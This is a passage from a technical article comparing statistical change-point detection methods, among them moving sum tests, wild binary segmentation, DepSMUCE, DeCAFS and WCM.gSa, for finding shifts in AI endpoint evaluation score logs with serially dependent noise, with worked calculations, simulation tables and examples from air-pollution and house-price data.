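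Duplicates are possible too. Cho and Kirch (2021), in *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence*, treat both duplicates and false alarms as an unavoidable result of scanning the same runs at several bandwidths. They collect the dates from all bandwidths as candidates, then prune them by comparing sets of neighbouring candidates using the Schwarz criterion, which favours a close fit to the scores but adds a penalty for each change. Dates from the finest scan, including any false alarms, go through the same comparison. McGonigle and Cho use the simpler merging, so a tester worried about false alarms might prefer to combine their noise estimates with Cho and Kirch's pruning.

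### The 24-sample rule as a moving sum test

In their field study of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues used an alarm rule that is a moving sum test with one bandwidth, G = 24. If the endpoint returned only one token, their statistic S would be the absolute difference between the averages of the two 24-sample windows, which is |T_24|/√12.

The rule's threshold is not calibrated. The rule requires S to be at least 1.0, whether the endpoint is quiet or noisy. It also requires S to be 12 standard deviations above the average of 100 values of S. For one token with independent, bell-shaped noise, this second condition requires the difference between the windows to be about 8.0 times its standard deviation. Endpoints in the study had about 2,000 hours of data on average, and the 5% critical value for that length is 4.4 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, the rule is much stricter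 than necessary and would miss many changes that a calibrated test would find.

One advantage of the rule over a plain z-test is that it measures how much S itself varies, so its noise estimate includes the effect of serial dependence at its own segment length of 48 samples. But the estimate uses very little data, because the 100 values of S span 147 samples, enough for only three comparisons that share no data.

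After a jump, the later window fills up one sample at a time, so S climbs for 24 hours. If the running window of 100 earlier values extends to the current hour, it soon includes part of this climb, which inflates its standard deviation. Even after a jump far above the noise, S would then stay more than 12 standard deviations above those values for only three hours, by which time it would have reached an eighth of its full height. To avoid this, the running window would have to lag the current hour by at least a day.

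Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM control charts as a possible improvement. These charts raise alarms as data arrive and, despite their name, do not use the CUSUM statistic defined above. To search a log retrospectively, a tester could keep the same hourly samples and apply the moving sum test to the log probability of one token, with D_n as the threshold and a noise estimate for 48 samples. The tester could also run the test at some longer bandwidths.

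### Binary segmentation and short dips

Binary segmentation needs no bandwidth. It calculates the CUSUM statistic for every split of the whole log and takes the largest. If that exceeds a threshold, it records the date of the split, cuts the log in two there and repeats the search in each part. It stops when no part has a statistic above the threshold.

This works very well on log A. Splitting at run 600 puts 600 runs in the first part and 400 in the second, so the scaled statistic is √(600 × 400/1,000) × 3/5.06 ≈ 9.2. The threshold McGonigle and Cho recommend for such searches, explained below, is 4.8. No moving sum comes close to 9.2, because none uses all the data.

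Faults that a provider later repairs are harder to detect. In log B, the expected score is 12 points lower in runs 471 to 530 and then recovers. If the method splits the log after run 470, the first part is normal, but the second mixes 60 bad runs with 470 good ones, so its average is only 12 × 60/530 ≈ 1.36 points lower. The scaled statistic is √(470 × 530/1,000) × 1.36/5.06 ≈ 4.2, below the threshold of 4.8. A split after run 530 gives the same value with the opposite sign. In a log with typical noise at those two dates, the search would end without finding anything.

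The whole-log split would still catch the dip in slightly more than half of such logs, because noise that makes one edge of the dip look smaller tends to make the other look larger, and either edge can cross the threshold. For a dip of 8 points, the split's statistic is 2.8, and it would catch the dip in about 5% of logs. A moving sum with G = 30 has an expected value of 6.2 for the same dip, above its threshold of 4.2.

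When the method compares a dip of ℓ runs near the middle of a log of n runs with everything else, the dip's signal shrinks to about √(ℓ/n) of its full strength. For 60 runs out of 1,000, that is about a quarter.

Fryzlewicz gives an example in which binary segmentation goes wrong in another way. A series of 300 observations has changes at 130, 150 and 170, and the middle jump offsets the other two. The statistic for the whole series peaks near 100, where there is no change. When computed only on observations 101 to 200, it correctly locates the middle change. He proves that, for jumps of a fixed size, binary segmentation is reliable only if the distance between changes grows faster than n^(3/4), where n is the length of the series. This is a demanding condition for a method meant to find brief faults.

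### Wild binary segmentation

Fryzlewicz's solution, wild binary segmentation, calculates the statistic on many intervals with random start and end points, not only on the whole log. It tries every split in each interval and keeps the largest value across all the intervals. If that value exceeds the threshold, the method records the date of the split, cuts the log there and repeats the search on both sides, reusing the intervals that fit inside each part.

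Wild binary segmentation relies on some intervals containing just one change, with plenty of runs on either side. In log B, runs 1 to 500 include the fall but not the recovery. Splitting this interval after run 470 compares 470 normal runs with 30 bad ones and gives a scaled statistic of √(470 × 30/500) × 12/5.06 ≈ 12.6.

A random interval has a 5.5% chance of containing one edge of the dip with at least 30 runs on each side of that edge, so a hundred random intervals have a 99.6% chance of including at least one such lucky interval. Even with only 30 runs on each side, the expected statistic is above 9.

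The original method draws all its intervals at the start. After several cuts, few of them may lie inside the remaining parts, so the standard software draws up to 20,000. *Detecting possibly frequent change-points* (Fryzlewicz, 2018) introduced a second version, WBS2, which draws about 100 new intervals after each cut to focus the search on the parts that may still contain changes. McGonigle and Cho use WBS2 with 100 intervals from an evenly spaced grid instead of random ones, so the same log always gives the same dates.

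Their threshold is

C√(2 ln n), with C = 1.3.

The largest of n independent draws from a standard bell curve is typically around √(2 ln n), which is 3.72 for 1,000 runs. Multiplying by C = 1.3 gives a threshold of 4.83. Unlike the critical value of the moving sum test, this threshold is not derived from a chosen false-alarm rate, so a tester who wants a 5% rate has to find the right C by simulation.

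Fryzlewicz stopped relying on a simple threshold in his second paper because the noise level is hard to estimate when a log has many changes. He sorts the largest statistics from all stages of the search and looks for the steepest drop between consecutive values, using a threshold only as a secondary check. Both of his papers assume independent noise. McGonigle and Cho kept the threshold but used a noise estimate that is robust to the changes.

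### The two procedures in pseudocode

Both procedures look up the noise level by interval length. Here M is the longest length with its own estimate, and CUSUM(s, k, e) is the statistic T from above.

```
noise(L):
    L = min(L, M), rounded down to an even number
    return the square root of the noise estimate for length L

moving_sum_test:
    accepted = empty list
    for each bandwidth G, shortest first:
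        for k = G to n - G:
            z[k] = |CUSUM(k - G, k, k + G)| / noise(2G)
        for each k where z[k] > D_n(G, alpha)
                and z[k] is the largest within eta * G runs:
            if every accepted date is at least eta * G runs away:
                add k to accepted

wbs2(s, e):
    if e - s <= shortest: return
    best = 0
    for each of R intervals (l, r) between s and e,
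            at least "shortest" runs long:
        for k = l + 1 to r - 1:
            z = |CUSUM(l, k, r)| / noise(r - l)
            if z > best: best = z, date = k
    if best <= C * sqrt(2 * ln(n)): return
    record date
    wbs2(s, date)
    wbs2(date, e)

start with wbs2(0, n)
```

For 1,000 runs, the recommended settings are M = 79, R = 100, C = 1.3, η = 0.4 and a shortest interval of 60 runs.

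Suppose the first round of WBS2 on log B picks the fall after run 470. The second part of the log then starts with the 60 bad runs, followed by 470 good ones, and the recovery stands out with a statistic of 17.3. After the cut at run 530, the bad stretch is exactly 60 runs long, so WBS2 does not search inside it. The other two parts contain only noise, so the search normally ends there.

This table puts the expected statistics for both logs side by side.

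| Comparison | Threshold | Log A: lasting 3-point drop | Log B: 12-point dip for 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving sum, G = 30 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Moving sum, G = 60 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Moving sum, G = 90 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| Moving sum, G = 150 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| One split of the whole log | 4.8 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Best possible interval | 4.8 | 9.2 | 17.3 |

Wild binary segmentation does well on both logs because it can use the whole log for one and a shorter interval for the other.

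All four bandwidths detect log B's dip, but the longer ones date it badly. At G = 150, the later window contains the entire dip for every k from 380 to 470, so the statistic has a flat top 90 runs wide and noise determines the estimated date within it. The finest scan has already dated the fall to about run 470. If the coarsest scan dates it before run 410, the two dates are more than 60 runs apart, and the merging procedure reports one fall as two separate changes.

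Cho and Kirch cite a limit on how small a change any method can reliably detect in long logs with independent noise. If it also holds for log B, with the long-run standard deviation in place of the usual one, no method could reliably find a 60-run dip shallower than about 5.2 × √(2 ln(1,000/60))/√60 ≈ 1.6 points. The dip must be 3.4 points deep for the expected statistic on the best interval to reach the threshold, and 3.8 points deep for a moving sum with G = 60. Better methods may be able to find shallower dips, although a limit for very long logs is only a rough guide at 1,000 runs.

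### What happens if the analyst assumes independence

An analyst who ignores serial dependence would divide by 3, the standard deviation of a single run, instead of 5.06. The nominal thresholds stay the same, but much smaller differences exceed them. The table converts the moving sum test's thresholds to points and gives the resulting approximate false-alarm rate, calculated from the same limit formula as D_n.

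| Bandwidth | Smallest difference that triggers an alarm | The same, assuming independence | False-alarm rate, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 points | 3.3 points | 99% |
| 60 | 3.8 points | 2.2 points | 94% |
| 90 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points | 86% |
| 150 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 71% |

Wild binary segmentation's threshold of 4.83 effectively becomes 2.8 true standard deviations. The chance that noise alone pushes a single long comparison over the threshold rises from about one in 700,000 to one in 190, and the method makes thousands of comparisons in every round.

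With this mistake, the scan would also report a list of dates for an endpoint that never changed, and a tester could not tell that list from one for an endpoint that did. The mistake can look like an improvement because log A's drop now exceeds the threshold at G = 60, and log B's dip shows up in a single split of the whole log (7.1 against 4.8).

### How precise the dates are

A longer log makes a change easier to detect but hardly easier to date. Runs far from the change clearly belong to one level or the other. Only the runs close to it are in doubt, and a longer log has no more of those. Kirch and Reckruehm prove that, with a fixed number of changes, the dating error of their moving sum procedure stays bounded as the log grows, and that no method can improve on this rate. According to Cho and Kirch, the error for each change is inversely proportional to the square of the change's size,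 so halving the size roughly quadruples the error.

For a shift of δ points that is small compared with the noise, with long stable stretches on both sides, the best split of a fixed interval lands within about

11 s_∞²/δ²

runs of the true date 95% of the time, where s_∞² is the long-run variance. In log A this is 11 × 27/9 = 33 runs. Half of the estimates are much closer, within about 5 runs.

The moving sum test dates a change less precisely. When the candidate date moves by one run in a fixed interval, one score moves from one sum to the other. This counts double in the difference between the sums, so it adds 2² = 4 units of variance. In a moving sum, one score also leaves at the back and another enters at the front, which brings the total to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The margin is therefore 1.5 times as wide, or about 50 runs for log A. For log B's 12-point jumps, the same formulas give margins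 of two or three runs, though they are less accurate for jumps this large.

Fifty hourly runs take about two days, so a tester who wants to match log A's drop to a provider's announcement should look at several days on either side of the reported date.

Real data show the same pattern. McGonigle and Cho applied both procedures to daily nitrogen dioxide levels on a busy London road from 2000 to 2021. Each found four changes:

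| Wild binary segmentation | Moving sum test | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2003 | 11 January 2003 | 20 days |
| 25 July 2010 | 6 March 2010 | 141 days |
| 10 March 2019 | 30 December 2018 | 70 days |
| 18 March 2020 | 18 March 2020 | none |

Both methods give the same date for the last change, a drastic one at the start of the pandemic. That date is five days before the national lockdown began on 23 March, perhaps because people had already started to stay at home. The third change was probably caused by the low-emission zone that London introduced in April 2019. Both methods date it too early, the moving sum by three months, which could mislead someone looking for the cause.

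*Bootstrap confidence intervals for multiple change points based on moving sum procedures* (2021) resamples the data to estimate a margin of error for the date of each change. Its introduction calls the literature on this problem "relatively scarce". Any such resampling of evaluation logs has to keep neighbouring runs together to preserve their serial dependence.

### Splits near the end of an interval

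McGonigle and Cho estimate the noise from differences between blocks of equal length, so their estimate applies to splits in the middle of an interval. The moving sum test uses only those splits, but wild binary segmentation also tries splits near the ends, where the statistic can have a very different variance. If one side has a single run, the variance is close to that of a single run, however long the interval is.

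The table gives the true standard deviation of the CUSUM statistic in an interval of 60 runs. It covers the noise in logs A and B and an earlier section's MA(1) noise, in which each shock is mostly reversed one run later.

| Split after | AR(1), coefficient 0.5 | MA(1), coefficient −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 30 (what the method estimates) | 5.02 | 0.32 |
| Run 5 | 4.47 | 0.61 |
| Run 1 | 3.00 | 1.35 |

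With positive dependence, the method overestimates the noise near the ends, which reduces its power there but causes no false alarms. Negative dependence is more dangerous because it can cause false alarms. For the MA(1) noise, a split after the first run would exceed the threshold of 4.83 by chance in about 26% of intervals. With a hundred intervals, a false alarm would be almost certain.

Yet in McGonigle and Cho's simulations with this noise and 1,000 runs, WBS2 reported a change in only 5% to 10% of unchanged logs, depending on the tuning constant. Their program presumably skips splits close to the ends, although the published algorithm includes every split inside the interval. An implementation based on the paper should also skip them.

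Skipping the first and last 30 runs of each interval would be a natural choice, since 30 is also the shortest bandwidth of the moving sum test. The mismatch then nearly disappears for the noise in logs A and B. In an interval of 78 runs split after run 30, the true standard deviation is 5.05 and the method uses 5.06. Some mismatch remains when the dependence is stronger, and the consistency theorem for the noise estimate covers only the middle split. Under this rule, neither procedure can date a change in the last 30 runs of a log, so a tester with hourly runs would have to wait at least 30 hours after a change to find it.

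## How the methods compare in tests

McGonigle and Cho tested both procedures on simulated logs, where they knew the date of every change. For each kind of noise, they generated 1,000 logs of 1,000 runs with no change and 1,000 with four, after runs 200, 400, 600 and 800. The expected score alternately rises and falls by the same amount. Six of their noise models are stationary:

- **Independent:** bell-shaped noise without serial dependence.
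- **Heavy-tailed:** independent noise with more extreme values (a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom).
- **AR(1):** the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.9, rescaled so that a single run has a variance of 1.
- **AR(2):** each value keeps 50% of the previous one and 30% of the one before that.
- **MA(1):** the earlier example with a coefficient of −0.9.
- **ARCH(1):** values are uncorrelated, but a large one makes the next one more variable.

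They compared their procedures with three others that allow for serial dependence: DepSMUCE, from Dette and colleagues; DeCAFS, which Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*; and WCM.gSa, which Cho and Fryzlewicz (2022) proposed in *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence*.

### False alarms

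This table gives the percentage of unchanged logs in which each method reported a change. The ranges cover the two choices for the tuning constant v. The ARCH(1) column is for logs of 2,000 runs.

| Method | Independent | Heavy-tailed | AR(1) | AR(2) | MA(1) | ARCH(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBS2, segment-length noise | 3–5 | 1–4 | 3–6 | 4–5 | 5–10 | 3–5 |
| Moving sum, segment-length noise | 9–14 | 9–15 | 8–15 | 7–12 | 7–12 | 12–19 |
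| WBS2, true long-run variance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Moving sum, true long-run variance | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 3 |
| DepSMUCE, 5% level | 1 | 59 | 97 | 68 | 100 | 77 |
| DeCAFS | 2 | 90 | 60 | 73 | 0 | 90 |
| WCM.gSa | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the noise is estimated at each segment length, WBS2's false-alarm rate is near or below 5%, except for MA(1) noise, where one choice of v gives 10%. These rates are partly luck, because WBS2's threshold is not set from a chosen false-alarm rate. For independent noise, the same threshold with the true variance gives only 0.4%, so most of WBS2's false alarms there come from errors in the noise estimate.

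The moving sum test is meant to have a false-alarm rate of 5% but exceeds it for every kind of noise. Estimating the noise must cause some of the excess, in addition to the merging procedure that McGonigle and Cho point to, which accepts every date from the shortest bandwidth. For independent noise, the long-run variance is correct at every segment length, and using it instead of an estimate gives false alarms in only 4% of logs, with the same four bandwidths and the same merging. A tester who needs a true 5% rate would have to raise the threshold, using simulations that include the estimation step.

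The rows for the true long-run variance show the mismatch described in the earlier section. This variance is far too low for short segments of MA(1) noise and too high for AR(1) noise.

The length of the log also matters. The next table gives false-alarm percentages for AR(1) noise.

| Method | 500 runs | 1,000 runs | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBS2, segment-length noise | 10–14 | 3–6 | 2–3 |
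| Moving sum, segment-length noise | 11–17 | 8–15 | 8–12 |
| DepSMUCE, 5% level | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| DeCAFS | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| WCM.gSa | 16 | 5 | 1 |

Five hundred hourly runs take three weeks. For logs of that length with strong dependence, a tester should expect WBS2 to give a false alarm in about one of every seven to ten.

### Finding the changes

The percentage of 1,000-run logs with four changes in which each method reported exactly four was:

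| Method | Independent | Heavy-tailed | AR(1) | AR(2) | MA(1) | ARCH(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBS2, segment-length noise | 98–100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving sum, segment-length noise | 98 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98–99 |
| WBS2, true long-run variance | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Moving sum, true long-run variance | 86 | 84 | 89 | 97 | 0 | 88 |
| DepSMUCE, 5% level | 99 | 61 | 92 | 98 | 4 | 74 |
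| DeCAFS | 97 | 11 | 59 | 24 | 100 | 19 |
| WCM.gSa | 98 | 98 | 73 | 78 | 100 | 97 |

When noise is estimated at each segment length, the moving sum test rarely reports a fifth change in logs with four, although it gives false alarms in up to 17% of unchanged logs of the same length. This is probably because the four changes raise the noise estimate. The longest segment length with its own estimate has only about 24 squared differences, and the changes affect four to eight of them. The robust estimate limits their influence but is still too high, so the test gives fewer false alarms. The rates for unchanged logs are therefore the better guide for an endpoint that rarely changes.

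McGonigle and Cho also scored the dates with a covering metric. For each true segment, it takes the best-matching reported segment and divides the number of runs in both by the number in either. It then averages these ratios, weighted by true segment length, so a perfect score is 1. If a log of 1,000 runs has one change after run 600 and a method dates it to run 620, the two ratios are 600/620 and 380/400, and the score is about 0.96. For independent noise, WBS2 scored 0.973 to 0.976 and the moving sum test 0.965 to 0.967, which fits the theory that moving sums date changes less precisely.

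The high detection rates are weak evidence that the methods would catch subtle changes, because the simulated shifts were large. For every kind of noise except MA(1), each shift equalled the long-run standard deviation, which is 4.4 times the standard deviation of a single run for AR(1) noise and 3.3 times for AR(2). For MA(1), each shift was ten times the long-run standard deviation.

For a test of 100 fixed questions with independent noise of 2.2 points per run, a shift of one standard deviation changes the score by 2.2 points. In the simulations, such a shift lasts for 200 runs, or more than six months of daily tests. An interval with 200 runs on each side of the change has an expected statistic of 10, about twice WBS2's threshold of 4.83. A shift half as large would give 5, barely above the threshold. In the first section's example, misrouting 1% of requests lowered the score by 0.2 points,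 against noise of 4 points. The expected statistic for that shift would reach 4.83 only with about 19,000 runs on each side.

### DepSMUCE: the fewest steps that fit

DepSMUCE looks for the simplest step function that is compatible with the log. Wherever a candidate function stays level for ℓ runs, the method calculates

√ℓ × |average score − level|/σ̂ − √(2 ln(en/ℓ)),

where σ̂ is the estimated long-run standard deviation and e ≈ 2.718. It rejects the candidate if this exceeds a threshold on any stretch. Among the remaining functions with the fewest steps, it chooses the one that fits the scores best by least squares.

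Its weakness is the single noise estimate, which comes from blocks of 10 runs in a log of 1,000. Blocks this short miss most of the slow fluctuations in this AR(1) noise, and the method gives false alarms in 97% of unchanged logs. In logs with four changes, it still reports the right number of changes 92% of the time, partly because the shifts roughly double the average variance estimate.

For MA(1) noise, very short stretches are a more likely cause of the false alarms than an underestimate of the long-run variance, which is the explanation Cho and Fryzlewicz give. The formula for blocks of 10 overestimates that variance, giving about 0.28 when the true value is 0.01. A single run has a variance of 1.81, far above even 0.28. Very short stretches would also explain the 59% false-alarm rate for heavy-tailed noise, where the runs are independent and one extreme score can be enough to reject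 a level line.

In *Fast and Optimal Inference for Change Points in Piecewise Polynomials via Differencing*, Gavioli-Akilagun and Fryzlewicz (2023) confirmed the problem with strong positive dependence. They ran several methods on logs of 750 runs with no changes, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. DepSMUCE gave far too many false alarms when the noise was AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8.

DepSMUCE works much better when dependence is weak, as it may be in many daily evaluation logs. Dette and colleagues tested it on logs of 1,000 runs with five changes and a correlation of about 0.28 between neighbouring runs. With both methods set to allow too many changes in up to half of all logs, DepSMUCE found exactly five changes in 94.7% of the logs, compared with 6.9% for the original SMUCE, which assumes independence.

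### DeCAFS: a drifting mean

DeCAFS allows the expected score to drift between abrupt changes. It models this drift as a random walk, with a small random step at every run, and adds AR(1) noise. The method chooses the description of the log with the lowest total penalty. A step of size d adds a penalty of λd² or a fixed penalty β, whichever is lower, where λ is one divided by the variance of the ordinary steps. Any step larger than √(β/λ) therefore counts as an abrupt change.

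Romano and colleagues show the advantage on about 4,000 measurements of rock from a borehole, where the values fluctuate within each layer. Wild binary segmentation, with standard settings that assume independence, reports far too many changes, while DeCAFS divides the rock into layers much more plausibly. A tester could have a similar problem if an endpoint's expected score drifted slowly with traffic.

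McGonigle and Cho's simulated logs contain no drift, so they do not test DeCAFS on the problem it was designed for. Its false-alarm rate of 60% for AR(1) noise is still poor, because the method assumes this kind of noise. DeCAFS did worse with heavy tails, reporting six or more changes in 86% of the heavy-tailed logs that had four, probably because it treats an extreme score as a jump followed by a jump back. Evaluation logs can contain such scores, for example when a server fault causes most requests in one run to time out.

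DeCAFS did better in one of Cho and Fryzlewicz's tests, which had 15 changes in 2,000 runs and AR(1) noise with a coefficient of 0.9. It found exactly 15 changes in 76% of logs, compared with 32% for WCM.gSa and 1% for DepSMUCE. But it gave false alarms in 57% of logs without changes.

### WCM.gSa: modelling the dependence

WCM.gSa does not use the long-run variance. It first runs WBS2 without a threshold and ranks the candidate dates by their CUSUM statistics. In a long log, the statistics at true changes are much larger than the rest, so the method looks for the largest relative drops in the ranking. The dates ranked above each drop form a set, and by default the method keeps at most five sets.

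To choose between them, it fits an autoregressive model to the scores together with a separate level for each segment. The model predicts each score from up to ten previous ones. If it fits well, the remaining noise is uncorrelated and an ordinary variance describes it. For a stretch of N runs, the method calculates the Schwarz criterion,

(N/2) ln(remaining variance) + (changes + autoregressive coefficients) × penalty,

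where a lower value is better and the penalty is (ln n)^1.01, or about 7.0 for a log of 1,000 runs. It starts with the largest set and checks whether the dates that this set adds to the next smaller one lower the criterion. If they do not, it moves on to the smaller set.

Log A from the previous section has a lasting 3-point drop after run 600. Its noise has a variance of 9 and an AR(1) coefficient of 0.5, so subtracting half of the previous score from each score leaves a variance of 9 × (1 − 0.5²) = 6.75 and halves the drop to 1.5 points. Leaving out the change would add 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.5² = 0.54 to this variance, bringing it to 7.29. Including the change therefore lowers the first term by about 500 × ln(7.29/6.75) ≈ 38, far more than the penalty of 7, so the method keeps the change.

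An autoregressive model fitted without the changes can account for most of the shifts as strong dependence, which can make the comparison misleading. WCM.gSa avoids this by estimating the coefficients with the changes included, then reusing them when it calculates the criterion without the changes.

WCM.gSa is a better choice than WBS2 with segment-length noise if the log has at least 1,000 runs, the noise is stationary, and avoiding false alarms matters most. It did especially well with negative dependence, giving no false alarms and always finding exactly four changes. With strong positive dependence, it often reports too many changes in logs that contain some, as it did in 27% of the AR(1) logs with 1,000 runs and half of those with 500. It also keeps candidate dates at least 20 runs apart, so it cannot find both ends of a fault shorter than that.

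Cho and Fryzlewicz report false-alarm rates below 5% for all their logs of 300 runs or more. McGonigle and Cho report 16% for AR(1) logs of 500 runs. These results are compatible, since Cho and Fryzlewicz used 2,000 runs when they tested a coefficient of 0.9, but the difference shows how much such rates depend on the chosen simulations. Both teams tested their own method against rivals, and Cho was on both teams.

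### Air pollution in London

Real data are harder to score because nobody knows all the true changes. For the Marylebone Road nitrogen dioxide measurements from the previous section, we can at least compare the detected changes with known events. McGonigle and Cho took the square root of each of the 7,734 daily averages and removed seasonal patterns before searching for changes.

Their first detected change, a rise in January 2003, has a plausible cause. Around February 2003, London fitted buses and other heavy diesel vehicles with filters that convert nitric oxide into nitrogen dioxide. Cho and Fryzlewicz had also analysed the total of the two gases, which should not rise if one turns into the other, and found no change at that time. A tester could use a second measurement in the same way, for example by checking whether a fall in accuracy coincides with more replies in the wrong format.

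The last two changes also have the plausible causes already mentioned, but McGonigle and Cho do not explain the one in 2010. They matched events to dates after seeing the results and did not list in advance which events should have caused a change, so the comparison cannot show how many changes the methods missed.

DeCAFS reported 17 changes in this series, while the other methods reported four or five. In Cho and Fryzlewicz's slightly shorter version of the series, DeCAFS placed two changes on consecutive days, 3 and 4 March 2008. WCM.gSa found eight changes in that version but only four in McGonigle and Cho's. Cho and Fryzlewicz let WCM.gSa consider ten sets of dates instead of the usual five, which may explain part of the difference. A tester should therefore choose such settings before looking at the log.

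None of these papers applies its method to AI scores. McGonigle and Cho's other real series is of house prices, and Romano and colleagues also analysed gene expression in bacteria. A more direct test would use a model on the tester's own server. The tester could leave the model unchanged for several weeks to count false alarms, then alter its weights or system prompt on known dates. This test would still not reproduce the traffic and routing of a commercial endpoint.

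### Searching many logs at once

A tester who keeps a separate log for each task could search all the logs together. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data*, from July 2026, extends wild binary segmentation to many series with serial dependence. One of its two statistics adds up the squared CUSUM statistics of all series, which is good at detecting small shifts in many of them. The other takes the largest CUSUM statistic after scaling each by its series' noise level, which is better for detecting a large shift in just a few series.

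Suppose a tester has 100 independent task logs. For each log, the tester takes the difference between the averages before and after one fixed date and scales it to have a standard deviation of 1. If nothing has changed, the sum of the 100 squared differences averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and the largest difference exceeds 3.5 in about 5% of cases.

| Change | Expected sum of squares | Largest difference |
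|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks rise by 1, half fall by 1 | 200, or 7 standard deviations too high | Often below 3.5 |
| One task falls by 5 | 125, or 1.8 standard deviations too high | About 5 |

The sum detects the first change and the maximum detects the second. An average over all tasks would miss both changes. In the first, the gains and losses cancel, and in the second, the average falls by only half of its standard deviation.

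To test for a single change without knowing which kind to expect, the method combines the p-values p₁ and p₂ of the two statistics:

T = ½ tan(π(½ − p₁)) + ½ tan(π(½ − p₂)).

The combined p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π. For p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.5, T is 15.9 and the combined p-value is 0.02, so an uninformative second statistic only doubles the first p-value. When searching for several changes, the method instead gives each statistic its own threshold. It picks the shortest interval in which either statistic exceeds its threshold, cuts the log at the estimated date, and excludes runs near the cut from later searches.

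The method scales the series by long-run variances, not by noise levels estimated at each segment length, so it could have the same problems in short segments as the methods above. Its theory also requires noise in every series, so it cannot include a question that the model always gets right. Scores for whole tasks or subjects would suit it better than scores for single questions. *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis*, another 2026 paper on many series, found that its own method works well under mild serial dependence, but that strong dependence makes the estimated changes and their margins of error less reliable.

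## When the noise changes or the runs are irregular

The calculations so far assumed that the noise behaves the same way throughout the log, that runs are evenly spaced, and that a change applies to every request. Real evaluation logs can violate all three assumptions.

### A fall in accuracy changes the noise

A fall in accuracy on fresh questions also changes the noise. If accuracy on 100 fresh questions per run falls from 90% to 70%, the variance of a single answer rises from 0.09 to 0.21, and the standard deviation of a run's score rises from 3.0 to 4.6 points.

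A 20-point fall is easy to find, but it makes false alarms more likely afterwards. If the fall happens after run 900 of 1,000, a single noise estimate for the whole log is about 3.2 points, which is too low for the last 100 runs. Wild binary segmentation's threshold of 4.83 estimated standard deviations is then only 3.4 true standard deviations within those runs. The chance that noise alone pushes a single comparison over the threshold rises from about one in 700,000 to one in 1,300.

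When each run uses fresh questions, a tester can largely keep the noise from changing with accuracy by replacing each accuracy x (as a fraction) with arcsin √x, which has a variance of about 1/(4m) for m questions, whatever the accuracy. When every run uses the same questions, the noise need not change with accuracy. For example, if ten of 100 questions go from always right to always wrong, accuracy falls by 10 points but the variance stays the same.

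### A local noise estimate

Server load can also change the noise while the average stays level. McGonigle and Cho offer a local version of their noise estimate for such cases. To estimate the noise around run k for segments of length L, it uses only the 5L runs centred on k. These runs form ten blocks of L/2 runs, which give nine squared differences, and the method applies the same robust equation as before to these differences. It repeats this with shifted windows and takes the median. Runs too close to either end of the log for a full window get the nearest available estimate.

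McGonigle and Cho call this extension heuristic and prove nothing about it. They illustrate it with a log of 1,000 runs in which the noise is independent for the first half and follows an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.7 for the second. The mean shifts by 1 after run 300 and by 2 after run 700. With a bandwidth of 100, the expected moving sum statistic at the first shift is √50 ≈ 7.1 before scaling. The threshold should be about 4.0 at that point, but averaging the noise variance over both halves raises it to about 9.3. The scan misses the first shift with this global estimate but finds both shifts when the variance is estimated locally.

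But the local estimate is less precise than the global one. For 60-run segments in a log of 1,000 runs, its typical error is about 37%, compared with 20% for the global estimate, assuming independent, bell-shaped noise and no shifts. A longer log does not make it more precise, because the window stays at five segment lengths. For 60-run segments, the window is 300 runs, which covers twelve and a half days of hourly tests or ten months of daily ones.

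McGonigle and Cho tested the local version on three kinds of changing noise, which they number M7 to M9:

- **M7:** AR(1) noise whose coefficient falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2.
- **M8:** AR(1) noise whose coefficient moves from 0.5 to −0.5 and back.
- **M9:** MA(1) noise whose coefficient rises from 0 to 0.58, falls to −0.58 and returns to 0.

The set-up was otherwise the same as for stationary noise. The table gives the percentage of logs with no changes that had a false alarm, and the percentage of logs with four changes in which the method reported exactly four. Ranges again cover the two choices of tuning constant.

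| Method | M7: false alarm | M7: four found | M8: false alarm | M8: four found | M9: false alarm | M9: four found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBS2, local noise | 13–18 | 99 | 11–16 | 99–100 | 17–23 | 97 |
| Moving sum, local noise | 17–25 | 97 | 15–24 | 95–96 | 20–31 | 92–93 |
| DepSMUCE, 5% level | 75 | 72 | 22 | 31 | 13 | 1 |
| DeCAFS | 83 | 65 | 34 | 65 | 8 | 43 |
| WCM.gSa | 47 | 83 | 17 | 75 | 5 | 24 |

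WBS2 is clearly the best at counting changes, but it gives a false alarm in 11% to 23% of unchanged logs, compared with 1% to 10% when the noise is stationary. Most of the excess comes from errors in estimating the local long-run variance. With the true variance, the false-alarm rate is about 1% for M7 and M8 and 8% for M9. A tester who uses the local version should therefore raise the threshold and use simulations to find out by how much.

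Some competing methods raise fewer false alarms for M9, but they also miss real changes. Each simulated shift equals the local long-run standard deviation, so the last shift in M9, where the noise is lowest, is only about a quarter as large as the first. A single noise estimate for the whole log is too high there, and the competing methods often miss that shift. The simulations do not include WBS2 with the global noise estimate, so they cannot show how much of WBS2's success is due to the local estimate.

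### A burst of noise in house prices

The same problem arises in real data. McGonigle and Cho analysed monthly percentage changes in the price of detached houses in Somerset West and Taunton, in south-west England, from April 1995 to February 2022. The series became much more variable between 2007 and 2010, around the financial crisis.

| Method | Reported changes |
|---|---|
| WBS2, local noise | November 2004, June 2020 |
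| Moving sum, local noise | May 2004, May 2020 |
| DepSMUCE, 5% level | November 2004 |
| DepSMUCE, 20% level | September 2008 |
| DeCAFS | May 1999, January 2003, August 2008, January 2009 |
| WCM.gSa | May 1999, January 2003, September 2007, January 2009, August 2021 |

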